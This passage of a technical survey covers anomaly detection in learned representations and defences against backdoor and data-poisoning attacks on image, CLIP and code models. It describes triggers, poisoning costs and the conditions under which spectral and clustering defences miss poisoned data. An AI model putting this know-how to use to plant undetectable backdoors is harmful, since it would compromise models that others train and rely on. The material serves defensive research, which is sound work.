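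| Representation and detector | Held-out classes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| ResNet trained on the dataset, highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Same ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Same ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours on the ResNet | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The frozen DINOv2 encoder easily recognised foreign images but did poorly on held-out classes. The trained ResNet was better on held-out classes but much worse on foreign images. Yang and colleagues therefore use DINOv2 to reject foreign images and the ResNet to check the rest. This combination kept most of each encoder's strength, though it still detected held-out classes poorly.

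On colon tissue, using the ResNet's highest class probability as the detection score gave a false positive rate of 53.0%, averaged over eight foreign datasets. (The abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results give 38.2% for digits.) Nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 vectors reduced the average to 0.0%, and worked on chest X-rays as well as on everyday photographs.

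The theorem describes perfect compression, which real networks do not reach. Switching the same ResNet from class probabilities to the Mahalanobis distance cut the false positive rate on foreign images from 38.9% to 16.2%, so its vectors still held a good deal of information about the domain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly, and that a detector may fail to use available information, as the nearest-neighbour detector failed to do with expressions.

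Training without labels does not avoid the problem. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a matching result for self-supervised encoders. If the features that distinguish anomalous images are independent of those needed for the training task, ideal compression discards the distinguishing features, and no detector can recover them. Their example is a contrastive encoder that barely responds to the mouth and eyebrows, and so fails to detect unfamiliar facial expressions.

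Experiments by Reiss and colleagues support this. With vectors from the contrastive method CSI, even the linear classifier scored only 66.0 on expressions, compared with 89.2 with DINO vectors. A better detector or a few labels could improve detection with DINO, but much of the information seems to be missing from the CSI vectors.

### Which layer to use, and how the network was trained

After choosing an encoder, a developer must still choose which of its layers to use. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several kinds of image encoder, including CLIP, DINOv2 and networks trained with labels. The last layer was usually the best single choice, with rare exceptions that depended on the encoder.

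Combining layers sometimes worked better. For CLIP, their detector compares an image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one for each normal category, and flags the image if no category clearly matches. They averaged the detector's score over up to five layers, always including the last. They chose the layers using only normal images, taking the combination whose scores for those images were most concentrated.

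With ImageNet as the normal data and a medium-sized CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, this cut the share of missed anomalies from 42.3% to 30.7% at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. On anomalies similar to the normal images, the AUROC rose from 68.1 to 75.7. The share of missed anomalies fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for pictures of textures, but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for one collection of scenes.

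Averaging layers gained almost nothing for a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, whose miss rate went from 37.2% to 37.1%. Encoders trained with labels also changed little. According to Meza De la Jara and colleagues, averaging helps the smaller CLIP models because their layers contain different information but tend to agree on the category. They say the layers of other encoders are either largely redundant or produce conflicting results.

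How a network was trained also affects which detector works best on it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked 22 scoring rules on two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch in three ways and a pretrained transformer that was then fine-tuned. With VGG-13, rules based on the classifier's category scores did best on anomalies close to the normal images, and rules based on the positions of the vectors did better on more distant ones. With the transformer, the leading rules mostly measured how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of the normal data.

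They link these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's vectors to bunch around their class means as training proceeds, while the class means line up with the weights of the last layer. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the transformer. Models with similar collapse measurements also tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the measurements to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network of a different design, ResNet-18. The best detector on the list came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, reducing the shortfall by 55 to 80%. But the lists had about eight detectors each, and random lists of the same length reduced the shortfall by 30 to 61%. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predictions were no better than random lists.

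Representation and detector can be hard to separate. For example, scaling every vector to the same length could count as a change to either. Researchers had found the Mahalanobis distance unreliable on ImageNet until they applied this scaling. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's ImageNet tests, the Mahalanobis distance was the best rule in 34% of cases with the scaling and in 6% without it.

### Do the 2026 gains answer the 2023 warning?

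The two studies mostly test different kinds of anomaly. Barkley and colleagues used new object categories, new topics and images from other datasets. Reiss and colleagues also found this kind of anomaly easy to detect, with scores of 99.9 for new car models. Their warning was about attributes such as expression and hair colour, which Barkley and colleagues did not test.

The 2026 results are evidence against a strong reading of the warning, that adding coordinates must eventually hurt. In the 2023 model, a detector's advantage is proportional to $\Delta^2/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the anomaly's shift. An encoder with four times as many coordinates therefore gives the detector the same advantage if it makes the shift about 41% larger. The steady gains on the ImageNet test suggest that larger DINOv3 encoders separate object categories widely enough to more than offset their extra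 coordinates.

Larger encoders have helped less with subtler anomalies. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) found almost no difference on brain scans between the small DINOv3-S (AUROC 98.44) and the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B (98.38). *SubspaceAD* (2026) and *ReFP-AD* (2026) both found DINOv3-7B no better than the older DINOv2-G at detecting defects in manufactured goods. Most of these scores were so high that there was little room to improve. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), however, defect detection scores closely followed the encoders' accuracy at classifying ImageNet ($R^2$ = 0.91).

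De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, show that irrelevant variation still makes anomaly detection with DINOv3-L somewhat worse. Their detector compares each patch of an image with patches from normal images. They split the differences into 64 features per product category and had a language model label each feature as a sign of a defect, a distraction or unclear. Removing the distractions raised the average AUROC over 40 categories from 87.2 to 88.1, and also amplifying the defect features raised it to 88.6. On three products photographed under changed lighting, position or background, the full method raised the score from 60.7 to 66.0.

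The method needs some images of defects, a median of about ten per category in the main tests. A linear classifier trained on these and the normal images, with one averaged vector per image, scored only 78.7. Labels therefore don't guarantee success when they are few and the defect covers only a small part of the image.

The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether the representation matters more than the detector. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that normal images and anomalies often come from different datasets, so a detector can separate them using differences unrelated to the labels. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a frozen DINOv2 encoder had an average AUROC of 99.6 when the anomalies came from other datasets, but only 65.1 when they were held-out classes from the same dataset. The encoder was small, and a larger one might do better.

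The 2023 experiments also used plain nearest-neighbour distances. The Mahalanobis distance might reduce the influence of identity and head angle when searching for an unusual expression, because normal images vary widely in both. It would not help if expressions vary along the same directions. Neither study tested the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-L with the car and face images.

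## Why do backdoored training examples stand out in the network trained on them?

Backdoored examples stand out because the trigger alone predicts their label. Training strengthens any feature that predicts a label, so a trigger as small as one pixel can become a large and consistent part of the trained network's representations. A developer can therefore train a network on the suspect data and look for anomalies in its representations of that data. A frozen encoder lacks this advantage because its training didn't make it respond to the trigger.

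### A shortcut to the label

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposes that backdoored examples stand out because training strengthens the network's response to the backdoor trigger. One of its attacks adds photographs of planes, each with a grey pixel near the bottom right corner, to the CIFAR-10 training set under the label "bird". The training set also has 5,000 ordinary planes labelled "plane", so the network has to rely on the grey pixel, rather than wings or sky, to answer "bird". To fit the mislabelled planes, training has to strengthen the response to that pixel until it outweighs all the evidence for a plane.

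Networks usually learn the trigger quickly, as we would expect if it is an easy clue. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks. In the first few epochs, the loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones, and it fell fastest for the strongest attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases. The exceptions came from BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small pattern on the image. With this attack, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on backdoored examples than on clean ones, but the network still learned the backdoor well in the end.

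*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) works out the effect in a simplified mathematical model. A network trained on clean data has no unit that detects the trigger. Poisoning creates one, with a weight roughly proportional to $\pi$, the poisoned share of the data. The trigger's effect on the output grows as $\pi A^4$, where $A$ is the trigger's strength, compared with $\pi A^2$ when training cannot change the network's features. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore lets an attacker get the same effect with a sixteenth as many poisoned examples, compared with a quarter as many if the features are fixed.

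### The spectral algorithm

Tran and colleagues detect the amplified trigger in seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Group the training examples by label.
3. Run each example $x_i$ through the trained network and record its vector $R(x_i)$ at a late layer.
4. Within each label, subtract the mean vector $\hat{R}$ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$.
5. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred vectors vary most.
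6. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
7. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

An example 5 units from the mean along $v$ scores 25, regardless of its distance from the mean in other directions. Squaring is necessary because a singular vector has no fixed sign, so the poisoned examples may lie on either side of the mean.

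The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples with high scores. Since the developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, the algorithm removes examples from every label. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 250 poisoned images per label means removing 375 from each of the ten labels, or about 7.5% of the data.

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a coloured pixel, X or L as the trigger. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 reported runs. It left more than ten in only three runs, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. In that run, retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a network trained without poisoned data.

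The algorithm also worked on a varied class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and planted poisoned cars in it, and one round of removal eliminated all of them. When they planted poisoned pets in the car class instead, at most six remained.

The same test failed on raw pixels, even when Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger. The trigger was probably too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between photographs. With colour values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves an image by a squared distance of at most 3, so 500 poisoned images among 5,500 add at most 0.25 to the variance in any direction. The pixel variances of CIFAR-10 photographs add up to about 189, much of it in a few directions such as overall brightness.

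Simpler statistics on the learned vectors did not work well either. Clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially in length, and projecting them onto a random direction did not separate them. The score along $v$ is still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for removing backdoors.

### When separation is guaranteed

Tran and colleagues also prove a lemma about when the top singular vector must reveal the poison. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean vectors for one label, with mean $\mu_D$, and let $W$ be the distribution of poisoned vectors, with mean $\mu_W$. A share $\varepsilon$ of the vectors comes from $W$. Let $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, and suppose that neither distribution has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The lemma says that if

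$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold $t$ separates the two groups along $v$. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean vectors lie further than $t$ from the overall mean, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones lie closer.

The proof starts from the overall mean, $\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$. The clean mean differs from it by $\varepsilon\Delta$ and the poisoned mean by $-(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$. Each group's spread around the overall mean is its own covariance plus a term for this displacement, so the covariance of the mixture is

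$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\big(\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big) + \varepsilon\big(\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top\big)$$

$$= (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term, the spectral signature, adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ in the direction of $\Delta$ and none at right angles to it.

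The next step shows that $v$ must point roughly along $\Delta$. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along it is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. It is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2$, where $\langle v,\Delta\rangle$ is the distance between the two means along $v$. Combining these with the lemma's condition gives

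$$\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\left(6 - \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the bracket is 4.95, so the means lie at least $2.22\,\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of any distribution lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its mean. The scores measure distance from the overall mean, and the two groups' distances differ by $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gap between them. A threshold exists if this difference exceeds $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the difference is $0.9 \times 2.224 = 2.002$ times $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, just above the required 2.

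The published proof leaves out the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. When the poisoned share exceeds 5%, the argument therefore needs a constant larger than 6, such as 7.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 1/11. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary. The correction does not change the lemma's main conclusion that detection gets easier as the poisoned share grows, the means move apart, and the natural variation within the class shrinks.

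### Checking the lemma on planes labelled as birds

Tran and colleagues give enough statistics to check the lemma on the bird example. Adding the poisoned planes moved the mean vector by 6.194. The top singular value was 1,194 for the 5,000 clean birds and 1,613 for the birds and poisoned planes together. The calculation below assumes 500 poisoned planes.

The poisoned share is then $\varepsilon$ = 500/5,500 = 1/11. The mean moves by $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert = 6.194$, so $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is $6.194 \times 11 \approx 68.1$, and its square is about 4,600. The largest variance of the clean birds in any direction is $1{,}194^2/5{,}000 \approx 285$. The lemma therefore requires a squared distance of at least $6 \times 285 \times 11 \approx 18{,}800$, about four times the actual squared distance.

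The assumed count of 500 planes matters, but the other count used in the experiments, 250, cannot be right. The displacement cannot add more variance than the total along the top direction, and with 250 planes it would add 767 to a total of 496. With 500 planes, it adds about 384 and the total is $1{,}613^2/5{,}500 \approx 473$.

The guarantee therefore does not apply, yet detection worked. In the run that seems to match this example, only seven of the 500 poisoned planes remained. The guarantee also does not cover the cars planted among cats. On the same assumption, their squared distance is about 6,500, below the 13,700 that the lemma requires.

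The lemma's condition is so strict because it must hold for any distribution, however heavy its tails. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 9% of the vectors lie beyond a threshold only if the threshold is at least 3.3 standard deviations from the mean. For a normal distribution, 1.3 standard deviations are enough on one side. The condition is also strict because it uses the variance in the direction where birds vary most, although planes may differ from birds in a direction where birds vary less.

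Failing the lemma's condition therefore does not mean that detection will fail. A developer also could not check the condition in advance, because calculating $\Delta$ requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Only experiments can show that the algorithm works on real networks.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for a separate group of examples instead of a separate direction. They also trained a network on the suspect data and grouped the examples by label. They then reduced each example's vector from the last hidden layer to ten numbers and split each label's vectors into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.

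Since k-means always returns two clusters, the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- Train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
- Compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, and a cluster with only 15% of the examples is suspicious.
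- Measure how well two clusters fit the data. This was less reliable, as some poisoned classes scored no better than clean ones.

With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the network's activations classified 99.97% of the images correctly as clean or poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels classified only 58.6% correctly, worse than the 90% that a detector would get by flagging nothing. At 33% poison, pixel clustering improved to 90.8%. Clustering the activations made no errors on film reviews whose trigger was a made-up word at the end.

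Unlike Tran and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the fact that a poisoned image still largely resembles its original class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the target class. When they planted 4s, 5s and 6s in a class of higher digits, the vectors of the poisoned images lay close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. If this explanation is right, the trigger itself may matter little, and an encoder trained on clean data could also detect a plane mislabelled as a bird.

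Both effects probably contribute when the labels are wrong. Clean-label attacks help to separate them, because the poisoned images belong to the target class. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran the algorithm of Tran and colleagues on one such attack, which used 250 pictures of deer with small patches in the corners, and the algorithm removed all 250. This supports the amplification account, though not conclusively, since the attack also alters the deer to make them harder to recognise, and that alone might make their vectors unusual.

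Clustering works less well with subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that it separates the groups poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

### When the poison hides in a quiet direction

The spectral signature shrinks with the poisoned share $\varepsilon$, so when few examples are poisoned, the top direction may follow the natural variation among clean examples instead. Suppose clean vectors have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 2% of the data are poisoned and displaced by 20 along the second axis. The displacement adds $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 20^2 = 7.84$ to the variance along that axis, for a total of 8.84. The top direction is still the first axis, and scores along it do not separate the poisoned vectors from the clean ones, even though the two groups lie 20 standard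 deviations apart along the second.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the clean examples solves the problem. The variance is then 1 along the first axis and 8.84 along the second, so the second becomes the top direction. This is whitening, the same rescaling that the Mahalanobis distance uses.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the developer has only the mixture of clean and backdoored data. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that distort the covariance more than a normal distribution would allow. This estimator needs far more examples than dimensions, but they have only 5,000 images per label and each vector has 4,096 numbers. So they first reduce the vectors to the $k$ directions of greatest variance, choosing $k$ by an automatic rule.

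After whitening, the poison may be visible in one direction or spread over several. If $\tilde{h}$ is a whitened vector and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened vectors, the outlier score is

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^\top Q\,\tilde{h}}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Every direction counts equally when $\alpha = 0$, and only the direction with the most excess variance counts when $\alpha$ is very large. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ to give more weight to directions with more excess variance.

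The table gives the number of poisoned images that each of the three methods removed. The poisoned images were trucks labeled "deer" with a one-pixel trigger. The clustering method had an advantage because the experimenters specified which cluster contained more poisoned images.

| Poisoned images | Attack success without defence | Top direction | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
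| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

With 125 poisoned images, the top-direction method removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. Whitening needed a robust estimate of the covariance to remove nearly all the poisoned images. In a separate comparison on the same attack, it removed 124 of the 125 with the robust estimate and 51 with the ordinary covariance.

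These results for the original algorithm are much worse than those Tran and colleagues reported. On nine other pairs of classes with 500 poisoned images, it removed between 195 and 491, whereas in Tran and colleagues' tests it always removed at least 493 of 500 with a ResNet and 477 with a VGG network. Some of their triggers were larger than one pixel, which may explain part of the difference. The original success rates evidently depend on the attack and should not be taken as typical.

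SPECTRE can also fail. When Hayase and colleagues divided 125 poisoned images among three pixel triggers, SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images for two of the nine other pairs of classes. They suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on a different kind of attack, which plants triggers while a program condenses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked well in some cases on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another set of photographs. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* provides some theoretical support for SPECTRE, but only in a simplified setting.

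### Backdoors in models of code

Program code is a useful test of the amplification account because the poisoned examples don't have to come from one original class. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) trained networks to predict a method's name from its body. In their simplest attack, every poisoned method had the same trigger, a few lines of dead code that never run, and the same planted answer, "create entry". The poisoned methods came from all over the dataset, so they shared only the dead code and the planted answer. Other attacks varied the dead code at random, or used the correct name with "new" in front as the planted answer.

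Neither word counts nor the network's input embeddings for individual tokens separated the poisoned methods from clean ones, but the trained encoder's output did. In the simplest attack, with 5% of the Java methods poisoned, filtering by scores based on that output removed every poisoned method, and the backdoor stopped working. When the target for the same dead code was "new" followed by the method's correct name, filtering caught only 48.2% of the poisoned methods.

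Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi made two changes to the algorithm. A network that outputs a sequence of words has no small set of labels, so they scored the whole dataset together. They also replaced the top direction with the top ten, because dead code can affect the representation in several ways, and scored each vector by the length of its projection onto all ten.

Detection also depended on which vector was scored. The other network, code2seq, breaks a program into many paths through its syntax tree, and its encoder outputs the plain average of the path vectors. In the simplest attack, with 5% poison, scores based on this average caught only 17.6% of the poisoned methods, while scores based on the weighted averages that the network uses to choose each output word caught 96.9%. A plain average dilutes the few paths that contain the trigger, much as averaging the tokens of a long text dilutes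 one odd word.

Later studies mostly copied these settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they were a good choice. They trained two newer models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to summarise Python functions, and planted a false statement that a function loads safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of dead code, "grammatical" dead code that varies at random, and "adaptive" changes that depend on the surrounding code. For each of nine attacks, they compared 28 configurations of the detector. The table gives the attack's success rate after the flagged examples are removed and the model is retrained.

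| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Other settings did better in five of the nine cases. Le and colleagues count six, but in one of them both settings reduced the attack to 0%. The last column is optimistic, because finding the best settings required retraining many models and testing with the attacker's own trigger.

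The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the detector used one to three directions, but only 10.8% when it used ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, since a weak signature is unlikely to dominate the top direction. Le and colleagues recommend few directions at higher rates, but the evidence is weak because the corresponding averages at 5% poison were 75.9% and 82.2%, each with an uncertainty of more than ten points.

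They also question recall, the share of poisoned examples that the detector removes, as a measure of success. Recall correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well the defence worked after retraining, while the share of the remaining data that is clean correlated more strongly (0.76). This makes sense if a backdoor depends on how much poison is left, since removing 80% of a large amount can leave more than removing none of a small amount. A developer can't calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

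The results carried over only partly to Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. With 1% of the training data poisoned and 50 directions instead of ten, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. It stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. These round percentages suggest that each figure is based on very few test examples.

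If poisoned examples are visible because the network amplifies the trigger, spectral signatures and activation clustering should fail on poison without a trigger. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job and left the written task descriptions unchanged. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is 1 for perfect detection) was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. A program that searches code for known security flaws reached 0.70.

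The spectral result has a simpler explanation than a missing trigger. Improta took the vectors from the encoder, which reads only the description, and the attack changes only the code. A poisoned example therefore has the same vector as a clean example with the same description.

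## What does the approach assume about poisoned and modified examples?

Searching for tampered examples in a learned representation relies on five assumptions. The tampered examples must be rare among the examples the detector compares them with. The alteration must change an example's representation, and that change must be larger than the ordinary variation among clean examples. The detector must suit the pattern the tampered examples form. The encoder and any reference data must be trustworthy.

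Poisoned examples may be outliers that lie far from everything else, but they may also form a tight cluster or sit in an ordinary region among examples with a different label. A detector that finds one of these patterns can completely miss another.

### What happens when an assumption is false

The approach assumes that tampered examples are a minority of whatever the detector compares them with, which isn't always the whole dataset. If an attacker adds 6,000 planes labelled "bird" to the 5,000 real birds in CIFAR-10, the planes make up 11% of the dataset but 55% of the images with that label. A detector that compares birds only with birds will then flag the real birds as anomalies. The cost of poisoning makes such a majority unlikely in web-scale data. Huang and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker can poison 0.01% of such a dataset for about \$10, by buying expired web addresses that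 the dataset still links to, but that poisoning 0.1% costs about \$10,000.

If the encoder computes the same vector for an image with and without the trigger, no detector that uses only vectors can distinguish them. Improta's encoder, which never received the altered code as input, is an example.

A response can also be too small to use. Suppose that clean examples' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that tampering raises a score by $\delta$ on average without changing the spread. The difference between a random tampered score and a random clean one then has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

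$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. With the AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, a shift of one standard deviation gives 76 and a shift of three gives 98. Even at three, a threshold that catches 95% of the tampered examples also flags about 9% of the clean ones.

A detector can miss even a large shift if it measures the wrong property. The distance to the nearest neighbours is small for every member of a compact clump, as with the SMS spam in TAD-Bench. Clustering can find the clump but not a few scattered examples. A mislabelled image of a plane among correctly labelled ones is neither isolated nor clumped, so only its label can reveal the error.

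Finally, the approach assumes that the developer can trust the image encoder and the reference data. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) warns that attackers can release a backdoored encoder or poison the web data that others use to train one. *SAGE* (2026) compares each training image with verified images whose category and poison status are known, and removes the image if its poison score reaches 0.5. If someone mistakenly verifies a poisoned image as clean, similar images will look cleaner too.

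### A tight second cluster in labelled data

A trained classifier can represent backdoored images differently from clean images with the same label. Suppose its last layer computes the score for "bird" from only the first coordinate of a two-number vector. The vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(5, 8)$ then get the same score, so clean bird images can cluster around one and plane images with the trigger around the other.

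Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found such a separation on CIFAR-10 for two attacks, one that stamps a pattern on images and changes their labels, and another that keeps the labels correct. In plots of the trained classifier's vectors, the backdoored images formed their own cluster under both attacks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same separation for a classifier trained on data with 1% poison from all categories. The trigger worked every time, but images with the trigger stayed well apart from clean images of the target category.

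Two-dimensional plots distort distances, but the success of activation clustering and the spectral method on many attacks points the same way.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in image–text data

CLIP trains on images with captions, so there are no class labels to divide the data, and an attack can work with far less poison. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images in CLIP have unusually few close neighbours. Their procedure is simple:

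1. Train CLIP on the whole suspect collection.
2. Compute a vector for every image and every caption.
3. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs.
4. Score each image by its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, or by SLOF, which compares that distance with the neighbours' own. Both images and captions count as possible neighbours, and $k$ is 16.

They compared these scores with two methods built for labelled data. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples whose training loss is unusually low. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that produces the same model output on its own, and uses the size of that part as the score. The table gives the AUROC for some of the attacks. WaNet slightly warps the image, and the blended attack overlays a faint Hello Kitty picture on the whole image.

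| Image encoder and attack | Poisoned share | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | $k$-th neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch, wrong captions | 0.01% | 27.9 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 63.5 | 48.7 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-50, WaNet | 0.1% | 56.1 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, blended | 0.1% | 60.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
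| ViT-B/16, patch, wrong captions | 0.1% | 29.2 | 8.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| ViT-B/16, patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 57.8 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| ViT-B/16, blended | 0.1% | 65.4 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 88.4 |

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF scored above 97 on all ten attacks tested. Cognitive Distillation did well on most of them but did no better than chance when the captions were correct. Anti-Backdoor Learning did badly on all ten, possibly because the loss for a pair in CLIP depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

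Detection was less reliable with ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The low score with correct captions may be partly due to a weak attack, since the trigger worked only 19% of the time. But SLOF scored only 88.4 on the blended attack, which worked 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other encoder on what remains.

Poisoned images have sparse neighbourhoods partly because they are so rare. If one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image has an 81% chance of being the only poisoned image in its batch of 2,048. Its 16 nearest neighbours are then all clean, and they lie far away because the trigger has moved its vector.

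Rarity cannot be the whole explanation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch contains about 102 poisoned images, enough for all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image to be poisoned too. The distance to the 16th neighbour still gave an AUROC of 100, so the poisoned images must also have been further from one another than clean images usually are. At 10%, that distance gave an AUROC of 95.4, far higher than SLOF's. The SLOF value of a poisoned image stays near 1 when its neighbours are also poisoned and equally spread out.

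Another measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, reversed completely as the poisoning rate rose. It describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Huang and colleagues treated high values as suspicious, which gave an AUROC of 99.3 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 69.8 at 0.1% and 0.3 at 1%. At 1%, the measure still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the poisoned images had the lower values, so a developer who deleted images with high values would have removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones.

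### An unplanned backdoor in CC3M

The experiments used CC3M, a public set of captioned web images. Scoring the whole set took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude first training CLIP on the suspect data, which took roughly 100 processor-hours per attack.

Huang and colleagues also scored CC3M without planting anything in it and looked at the images with the highest scores. Some were placeholders saying that the image was no longer available. Others were similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number icon. There were 798 of these cake pictures, about 0.03% of the collection. They have many close neighbors in the full collection, but a random batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one of them on average, so sampling in batches separates them.

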